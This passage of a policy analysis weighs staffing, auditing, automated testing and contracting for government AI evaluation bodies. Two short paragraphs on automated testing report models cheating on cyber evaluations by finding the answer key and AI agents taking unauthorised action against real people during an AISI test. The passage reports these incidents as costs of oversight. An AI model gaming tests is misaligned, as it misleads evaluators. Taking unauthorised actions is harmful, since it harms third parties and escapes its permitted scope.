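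California also hasn't published the number of posts for its register. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That would pay for 16 to 32 people at $309,000 per post, the rate Cal OES requested for AI reports. But the estimate included computer systems, and the law has changed since.

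That earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law's summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company a month later still has a reason to be lenient, in addition to wanting to be hired for next year's audit.

Business groups opposing the California bill said there were too few qualified auditors. Responding to similar doubts, Daniel Didech, the Illinois law's House sponsor, said that small specialist firms were emerging and that large accounting firms could also do the work. The accounting firms can probably assess internal controls, but they will need AI specialists to judge a developer's technical evidence, and AISI and CAISI want to hire the same specialists.

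Basic supervision of outside auditors needn't take much staff time. If a state spent 80 hours reviewing each of ten audit reports a year and 600 hours repeating one audit, it would need 1,400 hours, a little under one employee's working year. It should still employ two people who can do this work, as it should for any essential skill.

### What automated testing saves

AI testing already relies heavily on software that runs and scores the tests. AISI has released tools that search the records of long tests and stop a test when further runs would add little. Neither AISI nor CAISI has published how many staff hours this saves.

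How much time software saves depends on how much of the work is running tests. Suppose a 1,600-hour evaluation consists of 600 hours of running and scoring tests, 400 of reading records, 400 of designing tests and 200 of writing conclusions. If software cut the running and scoring by 90% and the reading by half, the evaluation would take 860 hours, or 46% less.

Staff may also have to read more. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer key instead of breaking into the test system gets a misleadingly high score. If catching this doubled the reading, the example evaluation would take 1,460 hours even with automated running and scoring, a saving of only 9%.

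Automated tests can also create more work when they go wrong. During a routine AISI cyber test in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff had to investigate the incident, disclose it and change the institute's security.

People still have to decide what a test should measure, how much computing power to give the model, whether the result is genuine and whether the test is safe to run. They also have to check the software that scores the answers. Above all, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political and legal judgement as well as a technical one.

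### Whether outside help is the only quick remedy

Governments have the strongest case for using outsiders when they need help within weeks. A contract can pay more than a civil service salary, and specialists can accept it without leaving their jobs. On 23 April 2025, DSIT announced that AISI needed an organisation to recruit and pay contributors to the International AI Safety Report, and DSIT had awarded the contract by 19 May (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025).

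Mila, a Canadian research institute, had already helped to deliver two earlier editions, so the department knew of at least one suitable organisation. Arrangements that start with an open competition or a new agreement took about as long as the example hire, or longer:

| Arrangement | What the count covers | Days |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Report contract | First notice to award | 26 |
| AI Office contract with FAR.AI | Tender reported open to winner's announcement | 200 |
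| Example hire | Manager's request to first day | 225 |
| UK–US joint testing | Agreement to first published test | 231 |
| Scientific Panel | Call for applications to appointment | 350 |

The count for the FAR.AI contract starts on 17 July 2025, when Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that bidding was open. The contract still added capacity faster than hiring one person at a time, because it brought in several organisations at once.

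The objection to relying on outsiders is that a body without its own experts can't tell a good bid from a bad one, write useful instructions or notice a faulty result. The offshore drilling inspectors who relied on company representatives to explain equipment had this problem, as did the FAA when Boeing's staff checked the 737 MAX. According to OPM, Kupor has said that the US government has "a very heavy reliance on contractors and consultants" and that he wants more technical talent to stay in government.

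Contractors also can't supply all the knowledge that government specialists have. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has said that governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling to tests of its models. Some of that knowledge is secret, so an outside group may never see it.

The reply is right about the first few posts, but it doesn't show that a body should do all its own testing. In the contract example, the AI Office spends 700 hours overseeing each test. A team of eight, with two people for each essential skill, has 12,000 productive hours a year, so it could oversee about 17 such tests if it did nothing else. That is roughly three times the five or six it could complete alone while also building new tests. A team of fewer than eight would have one specialist or none in at least one essential skill, so nobody could give a second opinion on the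 contractor's results in that area.

A new office should therefore fill all eight posts before it signs large testing contracts. If it can't wait, it could borrow a specialist from another government for a few months to write the first contract and judge the bids.
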